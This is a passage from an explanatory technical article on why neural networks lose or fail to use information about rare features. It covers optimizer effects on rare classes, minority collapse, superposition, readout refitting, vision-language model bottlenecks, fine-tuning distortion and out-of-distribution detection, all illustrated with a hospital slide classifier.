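The gradual rise in the image models may be consistent with the sudden jumps in the biography experiments. Every invented fact had the same frequency and difficulty, so the whole set crossed the threshold together. Concepts on the web vary in both. If each had its own threshold, average accuracy over many concepts would rise gradually even if each concept were learned abruptly.

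### Rare classes learn slowly

The knapsack account concerns what a network would keep after enough training. Rare inputs are also at a disadvantage during training, because they contribute little to each update.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a deliberately simple case. Each class k has one weight, which starts at a distance w_k(0) from its best value. Plain gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its gradient, and the gradient for class k is proportional to the class's frequency π_k. After t steps with step size η, the remaining distance is

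w_k(t) = (1 − η × π_k)^t × w_k(0).

With η = 1, the weights for a class that makes up 10% of the data get within 1% of their target in 44 steps, while those for a class that makes up 0.01% need about 46,000. A larger η would help the rare class, but beyond a certain size it makes the weights for common classes swing back and forth without settling.

Kunstner and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier trained with cross-entropy, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k × t), where π_k is the class's frequency and t is the number of training steps. A class that is 1,000 times rarer therefore needs 1,000 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

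*Adam*, the usual training method for language models, removes much of this handicap. It divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Kunstner and colleagues proved that under a simplified relative of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, the loss on a class falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the class's frequency. They could not prove this for Adam itself.

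One experiment compared training methods on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with tokens sorted by frequency into ten groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Plain gradient descent on random batches made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while the Adam optimizer made progress on all ten.

To check that frequency was responsible, they created the same imbalance in images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made each new class by adding a "barcode" to one corner of existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which contained half of all the images, whereas Adam learned both halves. The problem arose even when each update used the entire dataset, so it wasn't caused by small batches missing the rare classes by chance.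 Giving the rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent.

However, rarity isn't enough to cause the slowdown. If the inputs are so different that learning one has no effect on the others, gradient descent can learn common and rare classes equally fast.

These results concern rare *classes*, but slides with the rare cell belong to a common class, "tumour". Kunstner and colleagues suggest that a feature's frequency could affect a network's inner layers in a similar way, but they didn't test this. Slow learning under plain gradient descent also can't easily explain the forgotten biographies, because developers normally train networks of that type with Adam.

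### When rare classes merge

A network can also reach a point where it treats all the rare classes as one. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this from a simplified theory and then observed it in real networks.

Fang and colleagues' theory again lets the network place each example's vector anywhere. It limits the average squared length of the vectors and of the readout's weights instead of using weight decay. With equal class sizes, the best arrangement is the even spacing of neural collapse. They then divided the classes into large and small and increased the ratio between their sizes.

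As the ratio rose, the readout's weights for the small classes pointed in increasingly similar directions. At a finite ratio they became identical, an effect called *minority collapse*. For any given input, the network then assigns all the small classes equal probability. Its output may still show that an image belongs to one of the small classes, but not which one.

The large classes cause the merger because they account for nearly all of the average loss. The network lowers that loss most by using its limited weight lengths to separate the large classes from each other. Stronger weight decay limits those lengths further, and in the experiments it caused the collapse at a lower ratio. Fang and colleagues proved that the weights merge as the ratio goes to infinity. Their evidence that this happens at a finite ratio comes from numerical solutions and trained networks.

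In those networks, the collapse could require an extreme imbalance. With seven large classes, ResNet-18 collapsed on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 5,000, where each small class had one training image. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs, it collapsed at a ratio of 3,000, with two images per small class. But even at lower ratios, the weights for small classes were closer together than those for large ones.

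Another of their experiments separates the effect of imbalance from the effect of having few examples. They kept five or six training images in each small class and increased the size of the large classes from the same number to 1,000 times as many. As the large classes grew, test accuracy on the small ones fell, sometimes below 10%. So adding data only to common classes can reduce accuracy on rare ones.

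A simple remedy is *oversampling*, which repeats the images from small classes during training. The table gives test accuracy on the small classes of FashionMNIST when the large classes have 1,000 times as many images.

| Network | Large classes | Without oversampling | With oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG-11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% |
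| ResNet-18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Oversampling adds no new images, so the gains show that the original networks missed something they could have learned from their training data. These gains are the best from four repetition rates, chosen by test accuracy, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Repeating the small classes 1,000 times, which would fully balance the data, never gave the best result. A network that sees the same six images thousands of times may memorise them.

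### More features than directions

Rare features may also have to compete for directions in the vector. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a vector of 512 numbers could represent only 512 features. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than that by letting their directions overlap.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. The features differed in importance. The outcome depended on how often they were active:

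- When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three.
- When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features as two pairs, with the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

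Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the readout for an inactive neighbour is 0.31. The network can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.31 and using a ReLU to set negative values to zero. If the features on both sides are active at once, the false signal is 0.62, and half of it remains after the subtraction. This is uncommon when features are seldom active.

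A model can therefore fit more features into the same space if all of them are rare. But if some are rarer than others, the rarer ones contribute less to the average loss, so the model leaves them out first when it can't fit every feature.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested both effects with up to 10,000 features. In one set of networks, every feature was equally common and equally important, and an average of 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks divided these features into two groups, one with vectors of normal length and one with vectors close to zero. As the networks got wider, the second group shrank and then vanished. For large numbers of features, the width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to E × log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. By this formula, with 10,000 features,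 doubling E from 50 to 100 raises the required width by about 74%.

When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the networks were more likely to represent the common ones. They also needed to be wider before they represented all the features.

Large language models may be wide enough not to drop any features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, distinguish weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most common features and leaves out the rest, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them with overlap. They switched a toy network between the two by changing its weight decay. Strong weight decay eliminated the rare features, which fits the earlier finding that removing weight decay can make a representation more useful for new tasks.

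Liu and colleagues then found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. These models have to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. Their rare tokens are therefore more likely to be faint or noisy than absent. In the toy networks with strong superposition, common features tended to have longer vectors than rare ones, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that rarer features were weaker.

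### What a narrow copy loses

Compressing a language model into a narrower one should make it lose some features. Sarkar and Deka (*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, 2026) tried this through *distillation*, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their teacher used vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the narrowest of their five students used vectors of 128.

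The teacher's features were counted with a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that describes each vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. It found about 28,700 features, each active less than 1% of the time. A formula from signal recovery theory suggested that a network can hold about 27 such features per dimension. At that rate, the narrowest student would have room for 3,446 features and lose the other 25,219, or 88% of the total.

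Sarkar and Deka fitted linear probes to detect whether a text was a question, was in French, contained code, or was about sport, law or medicine. All six properties remained readable in the narrowest student, despite the predicted losses. Probe accuracy differed from the teacher's by an average of 1.3 percentage points. It fell from 99.4% to 98.9% for French and rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for code.

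The researchers attribute the student's higher loss to thousands of fine details. They suggest that it can still identify broad topics because hundreds of features support each one, and enough of them survive. This is plausible, but they inferred the missing features from the formula rather than observing them. After calibration, the formula's predictions closely matched the students' losses, but there were only five students, and a simple power law matched them slightly better. They also report the formula's accuracy on toy networks inconsistently. The abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, while the main text lists 93.9% as the average percentage *error*.

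The probes show that common, broad concepts can survive a large cut in width, but not what happens to rare ones. Finding that out would require choosing features that the formula predicts the student will lose and testing for each one, which Sarkar and Deka name as a next step.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are also more likely to miss rare things. In visual search experiments, participants report whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They typically miss about 10% of targets when half the images contain one, and 30 to 40% when targets are rare. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern, known as the *low-prevalence effect*.

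A person might miss a rare target because they represent it poorly or because they require more evidence before reporting one. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity* measures how well someone can distinguish images with a target from images without one, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they require before answering "present".

Suppose a screener detects 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags. If the screener becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm but stays just as sensitive to the difference between targets and harmless bags, the detection rate might fall to 65% and the false alarm rate to 1.5%. Misses would then rise from 10% to 35%.

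*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting a target became much stricter, by 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change significantly, with an estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

The shift was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was no target, which presumably strengthened their expectation that there wouldn't be one next time. Without feedback, people who categorize items one at a time can even shift the other way and start to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer.

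The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their standards.

Two other experiments suggest that caution isn't the whole explanation. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to look for a T or an O among similar letters, each present in 10% of ordinary trials. They then mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, usually the same letter. Detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68% to 76%.

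Eye tracking showed that the extra trials helped because people looked earlier at letters that resembled the more frequent target. They did not inspect more letters before giving up. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the rate at which they looked straight at a target and still rejected it did not change significantly. In a related experiment, the extra trials did not help people find a target that never appeared in those trials.

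If someone never looks directly at a target, a more lenient standard for identifying it won't help much. This failure resembles an encoder leaving out information, except that it can change within an hour. Because false alarms were close to zero throughout, the standard is difficult to measure from the answers alone, so the eye movements are better evidence.

The other experiment points to boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether their minds had wandered. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. The evidence for cause is weaker than in Becker's experiment because the researchers relied on self-reports and did not control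 when people's minds wandered.

People can miss rare targets because they hesitate to report them, don't look at them or aren't paying attention, even if they can still recognise them. The low-prevalence effect is therefore poor evidence that brains represent rare things badly, although efficient coding gives other reasons to expect that they do.

### Threshold or representation in networks?

A network may also miss rare cases because its threshold is strict, even though its representation is good. Suppose the slide classifier had a separate output for the rare cell, and that one slide's appearance was 1,000 times as likely with the cell as without it. At the hospital, where 1 in 10,000 slides contains the cell, the probability that this slide contains it is only about 9%, so a well-calibrated network would output "no". In the clinic where half the slides contain the cell, the same evidence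 implies a probability of 99.9%. The network would need only a correction for the new frequency, and its representation could stay the same.

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the problem lies in the readout. They trained a network on a version of ImageNet in which some classes had over 1,000 images and others as few as five. They then froze the encoder and refitted the readout on images drawn equally from every class. Accuracy on classes with 20 or fewer images rose from about 8% to 27%, while accuracy on the largest classes fell from about 66% to 62%.

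Much of the original failure was therefore in the readout, which had not used the information about rare classes that the frozen vectors already contained. Kang and colleagues also found that encoders trained on data with its natural imbalance generally gave the best results after the readout was refitted. Balancing the data from the start can make the representation worse, perhaps because the network then trains so often on the same few images.

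The remaining gap between 27% and 62% is harder to interpret. The encoder may represent rare classes poorly, or a readout fitted to a handful of images may not find the right weights even if the information is there. Fitting the readout to many new images of the rare classes would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the shortage of examples without changing the encoder.

Minority collapse could similarly be limited to the readout or extend to the representation. Fang and colleagues observed the readout's weights for rare classes merging, and new weights could separate those classes again if their vectors remained distinct. In their idealised theory, the vectors should also merge, because separating them no longer lowers the loss once the weights are identical. In a real network, the vectors may keep some of their differences.

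A strict threshold is a much less likely explanation for the biographies. No general pattern would have led the network to favour another birthplace over the correct one, and the loss on held-out biographies showed that it had given the correct answers little extra probability. The network may still have stored faint traces of the facts, but after 3,000 exposures any such traces had almost no effect on its predictions.

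## Is the missing information gone, or only unused?

You can't tell from a wrong answer whether a network lost a feature or just failed to use it. The hospital can refit the readout in minutes with a modest number of labelled slides, but refitting can't recover a lost feature.

### One classifier, two new stains

Suppose the slide classifier's vector contains a single number,

z = max(0, s + c).

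Here s reflects cell shape (+1 for tumours, −1 for healthy tissue), and c is the effect of the stain. In the hospital's own slides c is 0, so z is 1 for tumours and 0 for healthy tissue. The readout outputs "tumour" when z exceeds 0.5.

A new stain with c = 2 raises z to 3 for tumours and 1 for healthy tissue. The classifier now labels every slide "tumour", but moving the threshold to 2 makes it perfect again. A stain with c = −2 makes z equal 0 for every slide, so the classifier labels them all "no tumour". No new readout can separate tumours from healthy tissue in this case, because both now have the same vector. On a test set with equal numbers of each, accuracy is 50% under both stains, even though a new threshold fixes the first failure and the second requires a new encoder.

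### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether classifiers that depend on a misleading feature have also learned the useful one. Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset in which the network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56 images.

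The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups (combinations of bird and background) was 74.9%. They then froze the encoder, discarded the readout and fitted a new one on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it does worst on, reached 91.4%.

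They repeated the test on three other tasks:

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
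| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group, such as a religion | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading feature usually gives the right answer.

The encoder stayed the same, so its vectors must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds. Another experiment supports this, in which the researchers trained a network on images where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

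The bird networks may have learned to recognise birds from ImageNet, which contains many species, before they were trained on images with misleading backgrounds. To rule out this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of images like the digit-and-photograph pairs described earlier. The handwritten digit at the top was the misleading feature, and the garment or vehicle at the bottom always determined the correct label.

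When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new readout still identified the garments with high accuracy, but it did much worse on the vehicles, which are harder to recognise. When the digit matched only 99% of the time, a new readout did well on both. The vectors therefore still contained information about the garments, even when a perfect shortcut kept that information from affecting the answers.

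### What the new readout did not recover

Even at 99%, the recovery was incomplete. Yang and colleagues compare the refitted readout with a network trained directly on data in which the digit doesn't predict the label:

| Useful feature | Trained directly | New readout on the old encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Garment (MNIST-Fashion) | 97% | 94% |
| Vehicle (MNIST-CIFAR) | 90% | 81% |

The new readout makes about twice as many errors in each case. Yang and colleagues conclude that the old encoder lacks some of the necessary features, which no linear readout can restore.

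That is plausible, especially for the vehicles, but the gap has other possible causes. The readout had a limited number of balanced examples, and a faint feature might need more. The comparison may also be slightly unfair. In the original experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark was a network trained and tested on images with the digits blacked out, which is easier than learning to ignore digits that vary. If Yang and colleagues took their figures from that benchmark, part of the gap comes from the easier images.

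A new readout had a smaller effect on *shape bias*, which researchers measure with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of these images by shape. Refitting its readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Shape bias measures which feature a network prefers, not how well it can recognise shapes. The difference therefore doesn't directly measure missing information, but it does show that a new readout can't always reproduce the effect of retraining the encoder.

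### When the readout is a language model

In a *vision-language model*, the readout is a large network. An encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network converts them into a form a language model can process, and the language model answers questions in text. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the full model's answers with what they could read directly from the encoder.

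One task uses two photographs of the same scene, taken in different light or from different angles. A dot marks a point in the first photograph, and the model must choose which of four dots in the second marks the same point. To test the encoder on its own, the researchers compared its vector at the first dot with its vectors at the other four and chose the most similar. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels or text, this method was correct 81.9% of the time. A vision-language model with the same encoder scored 17.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

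| Task, using DINOv2 | Direct reading | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Matching part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
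| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

The full model often did little better with the real image than with a blank one, and it favoured similar answers in both cases.

The direct readings had an advantage, because the researchers chose a suitable calculation for each task and trained a separate network to estimate depth. The language model had to work out what to do from the question. To find out where the full model went wrong, Fu and colleagues ran three further tests:

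- They repeated the direct readings after the connecting network and after each layer of the language model. The information mostly survived, though for a few tasks it dropped sharply in the final layer.
- They added trainable vectors to the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples, which helped only slightly.
- They retrained the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped most.

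These results point to the language model as the main obstacle. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) even found that some image representations inside a language model worked better for matching points than the ones the model received as input. The language model evidently made the information easier to use without adding any.

Fu and colleagues' results also show why a full model's score is a poor way to rank encoders. DINOv2 was the best of four encoders on five of the six tasks when read directly, but it didn't produce the best full model on any of them.

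### Image pairs that CLIP barely distinguishes

In an earlier study, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues attributed the failures to the encoder instead. They examined CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions and serves as the encoder in many vision-language models. They searched for pairs of images that CLIP encoded as very similar vectors (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 encoded as clearly different ones (below 0.6). They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, for example whether a dog faces left or right.

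People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the models that Tong and colleagues tested in 2023 scored less than that. Models built on CLIP also tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. The team concluded that the encoder could be a bottleneck and found that adding DINOv2's vectors improved the answers.

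A similarity of 0.95 still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between two vectors, so the difference may be faint rather than absent. CLIP also produces a separate vector for each of several hundred patches of the image, in addition to the summary vector it compares with captions.

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested whether models could match captions to pairs of photographs that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. CLIP matched 49.0% of single images correctly but only 1.9% of pairs, because it usually chose the same caption for both images. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with the same frozen encoder, matched 93.2% of pairs correctly.

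The patch vectors explain much of the difference. When the researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, it scored 8.7% on these pairs, while a similarly trained version that received the patch vectors scored 68.9%. On the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, models with the frozen CLIP encoder scored between 30.7% and 50.0%, while CLIP itself scored 14.0%. So the encoder had kept at least some of the details that its summary vector seemed to lack. The remaining errors could come from either the encoder or the language model.

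### How many errors are failures of use?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often each kind of failure occurs. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Both are small open models, older than the strongest current systems, so the proportions may not hold for those systems.

Suppose the question is about the colour of a car, and the car is yellow. At each layer of the language model, the researchers took the vectors for the image patches that show the car and applied the model's output layer to them to rank every word in its vocabulary. A small classifier then used the rank of "yellow" relative to "red", "blue" and other colours to judge whether the vectors contained evidence for yellow. The image comes before the question in these models, so the patch vectors can't depend on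 the question. A second probe checked whether the model had located the car.

Both probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These probes can be wrong, for example if "banana" in the background makes "yellow" more likely, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and let a be the probability that the probe reports nothing when the evidence is absent. The probe must then report nothing in at least a share (1 − μ)a of the errors, which gives

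μ ≥ 1 − (share of errors with nothing reported) / a.

To estimate a, the researchers added noise to the object and measured how often the probe reported nothing. For LLaVA, the probe reported nothing in 15.6% of the original errors. If it reported nothing for 70% of the noisy images, μ would be at least 1 − 0.156/0.7, or about 78%. The published lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that the probe reports nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when the object is noisy. Nobody can check this assumption directly.

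Veikherman and colleagues then increased the language model's attention to the part of the image that showed the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, a difference that supports their diagnosis. But about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained, and the method requires someone to mark the object first. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoided that requirement by using the model's own deep layers to find the relevant region. Highlighting that region improved accuracy in four model families without any training.

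The failures may happen partly because language models depend on names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that vision-language models compare things much better when they can name them, although probes could read enough information from the vectors whether or not the things had names. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. If a vision-language model replaced the slide classifier, a cell type without a common name could be harder for it to report than one with a name, even if the encoder represented both equally well.

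### Fine-tuning can distort useful features

If a new readout isn't enough, the obvious next step is *fine-tuning*, which continues training the whole network on new data but can damage features it already has. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with fitting only a new readout, on both familiar data and ten shifted datasets. For example, they used photographs to test a network tuned on sketches, and satellite images of Africa and Europe to test one tuned on images of North America.

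| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| New readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New readout first, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how the damage happens. Suppose the encoder computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. In the new training data, x₂ is always 0. Fitting only the readout gives it a weight of 2, which is correct for every input.

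If we fine-tune the encoder as well, starting with a readout weight of 0, training raises both the readout's weight and the encoder's weight on x₁ until their product is 2. The encoder's weight on x₂ stays at 1, because an input that is always 0 produces no gradient. With very small steps, the readout's weight ends at about 1.25 and the encoder's weight on x₁ at about 1.6. The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is perfect on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0. A new readout can't correct both coefficients, because the encoder's only feature is now 1.6x₁ + x₂.

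It helps to fit the readout before fine-tuning the encoder. If the readout already has the right weight when fine-tuning begins, there is no error to correct, so the encoder stays the same.

Fine-tuning doesn't always cause the loss. It did better than a new readout on the two shifted datasets that closely resembled the training data, and it can also do better when the original features are poor. The evidence that distortion causes the loss in real networks is weaker than the accuracy results. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the vectors of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones, but in one test the difference was small (0.0188 against 0.0167). Fitting the readout first reduced both movements to about 0.001.

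In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm. They trained it on one task after another while repeating examples from earlier tasks. In familiar scenes, its success rate on the earlier tasks hardly fell. Under changed conditions, such as different lighting or camera angles, its success rate started lower and fell by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks.

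Ruiz and colleagues then fitted linear probes to predict the positions of the gripper and the object it was handling. Probes fitted on familiar scenes usually failed on the changed ones, often doing worse than guessing the same position every time. Probes fitted on the changed scenes recovered part of the information, so some of it was still there, but in a form that a readout for familiar scenes couldn't use. The researchers did not test whether a new readout would restore the robot's performance.

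Fine-tuning can also make a representation more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined Phikon-v2, a network for tissue slides, using a score that is 1 when clusters of vectors match a set of labels perfectly and about 0 when they match only by chance. Before fine-tuning, the clusters matched the medical centre that supplied the slide (0.46) but not whether the tissue contained cancer that had spread (0.00). Afterwards, they matched the biological class (0.67). The network may already have detected the cancer before fine-tuning, because clustering can miss faint features.

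### A diagnostic sequence

Suppose the slide classifier does badly after the laboratory changes its stain. Four tests, in order of increasing cost, can narrow down the cause.

Accuracy can be measured separately for each combination of stain, patient group and diagnosis. A drop in one group shows where the problem is, but not whether the encoder, the readout or the slides caused it. If the classifier still ranks tumours above healthy tissue within that group, a new threshold may be enough. Estimates from small groups are imprecise. With 16 correct answers out of 20, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Good results in every tested group are also no evidence of how the classifier performs on untested groups.

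**Probe each layer for the suspected feature.** Here that means fitting probes for cell shape on slides with the new stain. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, did the equivalent for vision-language models, comparing probes on the encoder, the connection and the language model's output with the final answers. There are three main outcomes:

- If probes succeed at every layer, the information is available, though perhaps unused. If probes fitted on the old stain fail on the new one while newly fitted ones succeed, the information has changed form.
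- If probes succeed early and fail late, the later layers are at fault, and a readout attached to an earlier layer may work.
- If probes fail everywhere, the feature may be absent, but it is worth trying a non-linear probe and more labelled slides before concluding that.

The same probes on an untrained network show how much of their success is due to training.

**The hospital can refit the readout on balanced data**, using new slides that show each diagnosis equally often under each stain, so that stain can't predict the answer. The encoder shouldn't have trained on these slides, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data worked less well. If accuracy recovers, the encoder had kept enough information and the hospital may need no further repair. If it doesn't, the cause could still be a shortage of labelled slides rather than missing information.

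**The refitted readout can be compared with a network trained directly on the new conditions.** If the readout reaches 85% accuracy and the new network 93%, the slides evidently contain information that the readout isn't getting from the old encoder. Refitting the readout on increasing numbers of labelled slides can show whether more labels would help. If accuracy is still rising, the gap may close. If it has levelled off at 85%, the encoder has either lost the information or stored it in a form that a linear readout can't use. A non-linear readout can test the second possibility.

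The comparison is informative only if the new network has enough data. If trained on only 200 slides, it might do worse than the refitted readout even if the old encoder had lost something important. If both reach 85% with plenty of data, either the slides contain no more information about the diagnosis or both networks have missed the same feature. A pathologist who does better on the same slides would rule out the first explanation.

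## Why can a system fail to notice that its inputs have changed?

A hospital will run diagnostic tests only if someone suspects a problem. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* is supposed to catch problems nobody suspects, such as an unannounced change in the laboratory's stain or an upload error that sends photographs of corridors to the slide classifier. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those above a threshold. Most detectors compute this score from the classifier's own vector or output, so they can miss changes in information that the classifier leaves out.

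### How detectors score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, measured as the probability it gives the top class (*maximum softmax probability*). *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists it among the "familiarity scores" used to decide whether an input belongs to a known class. A slide that gets 99% for "tumour" counts as familiar, and one that gets 55% counts as suspicious. The related *energy* score uses log Σ exp(s_c), which also reflects the size of the class scores s_c. If the scores for two classes change from 2 and 0 to 12 and 10, the top probability stays at 88%, but this logarithm rises from 2.1 to 12.1.

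Other detectors measure distance in representation space. A nearest-neighbour detector takes the distance from the input's vector to, for example, the 50th closest training vector. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the vector z with a class average μ, allowing for how much the training vectors usually vary:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the training vectors. If the directions vary independently, the formula divides each squared deviation by that direction's variance. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to d² in a direction with variance 1, but 0.09 in a direction with variance 100. The score is the distance to the nearest class average.

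*FPR@95* is the false alarm rate of a detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the hospital tests a detector on 20 corridor photographs and 100 ordinary slides, and adjusts the threshold until the detector rejects 19 of the photographs. If it now also rejects 53 of the slides, its FPR@95 is 53%. A perfect detector scores 0%, and one that assigns scores at random gets about 95%. (Some papers reverse the roles, so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and the figure is the share of unfamiliar ones that get through.)

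### Equal vectors get equal scores

A detector that uses only the vector has the same limit as a readout. If a corridor and a slide have the same vector, any formula gives them the same score, so the detector must accept both or reject both.

Nearly identical vectors cause nearly the same problem as identical ones. If a detector scores each input by the distance from its vector to the 50th nearest training vector, two inputs' scores can't differ by more than the distance between their vectors, so inputs whose vectors are 0.01 apart get scores that differ by at most 0.01.

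Confidence scores can fail to flag an unfamiliar input even when its vector is far from those of familiar inputs. *CORE* (2026) points out that class scores reflect only the part of the vector that the readout uses, so a detector based on them misses unfamiliar inputs that get confident answers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) demonstrates this with altered CIFAR-10 images that the network still classified correctly and confidently. The paper reports that no human could label these images, though its test with people was a pilot with five participants. Detectors based on softmax confidence or energy rejected none of the images, while a Mahalanobis detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images rejected all of them.

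A distance can also miss information that the vector contains. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that distances dilute evidence found in only a few directions. Suppose the slide classifier's vectors have 512 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and a new stain shifts one of them by 5. For ordinary slides, d² averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds 25 on average, which is less than one standard deviation. A probe for that direction would measure a shift of five standard deviations.

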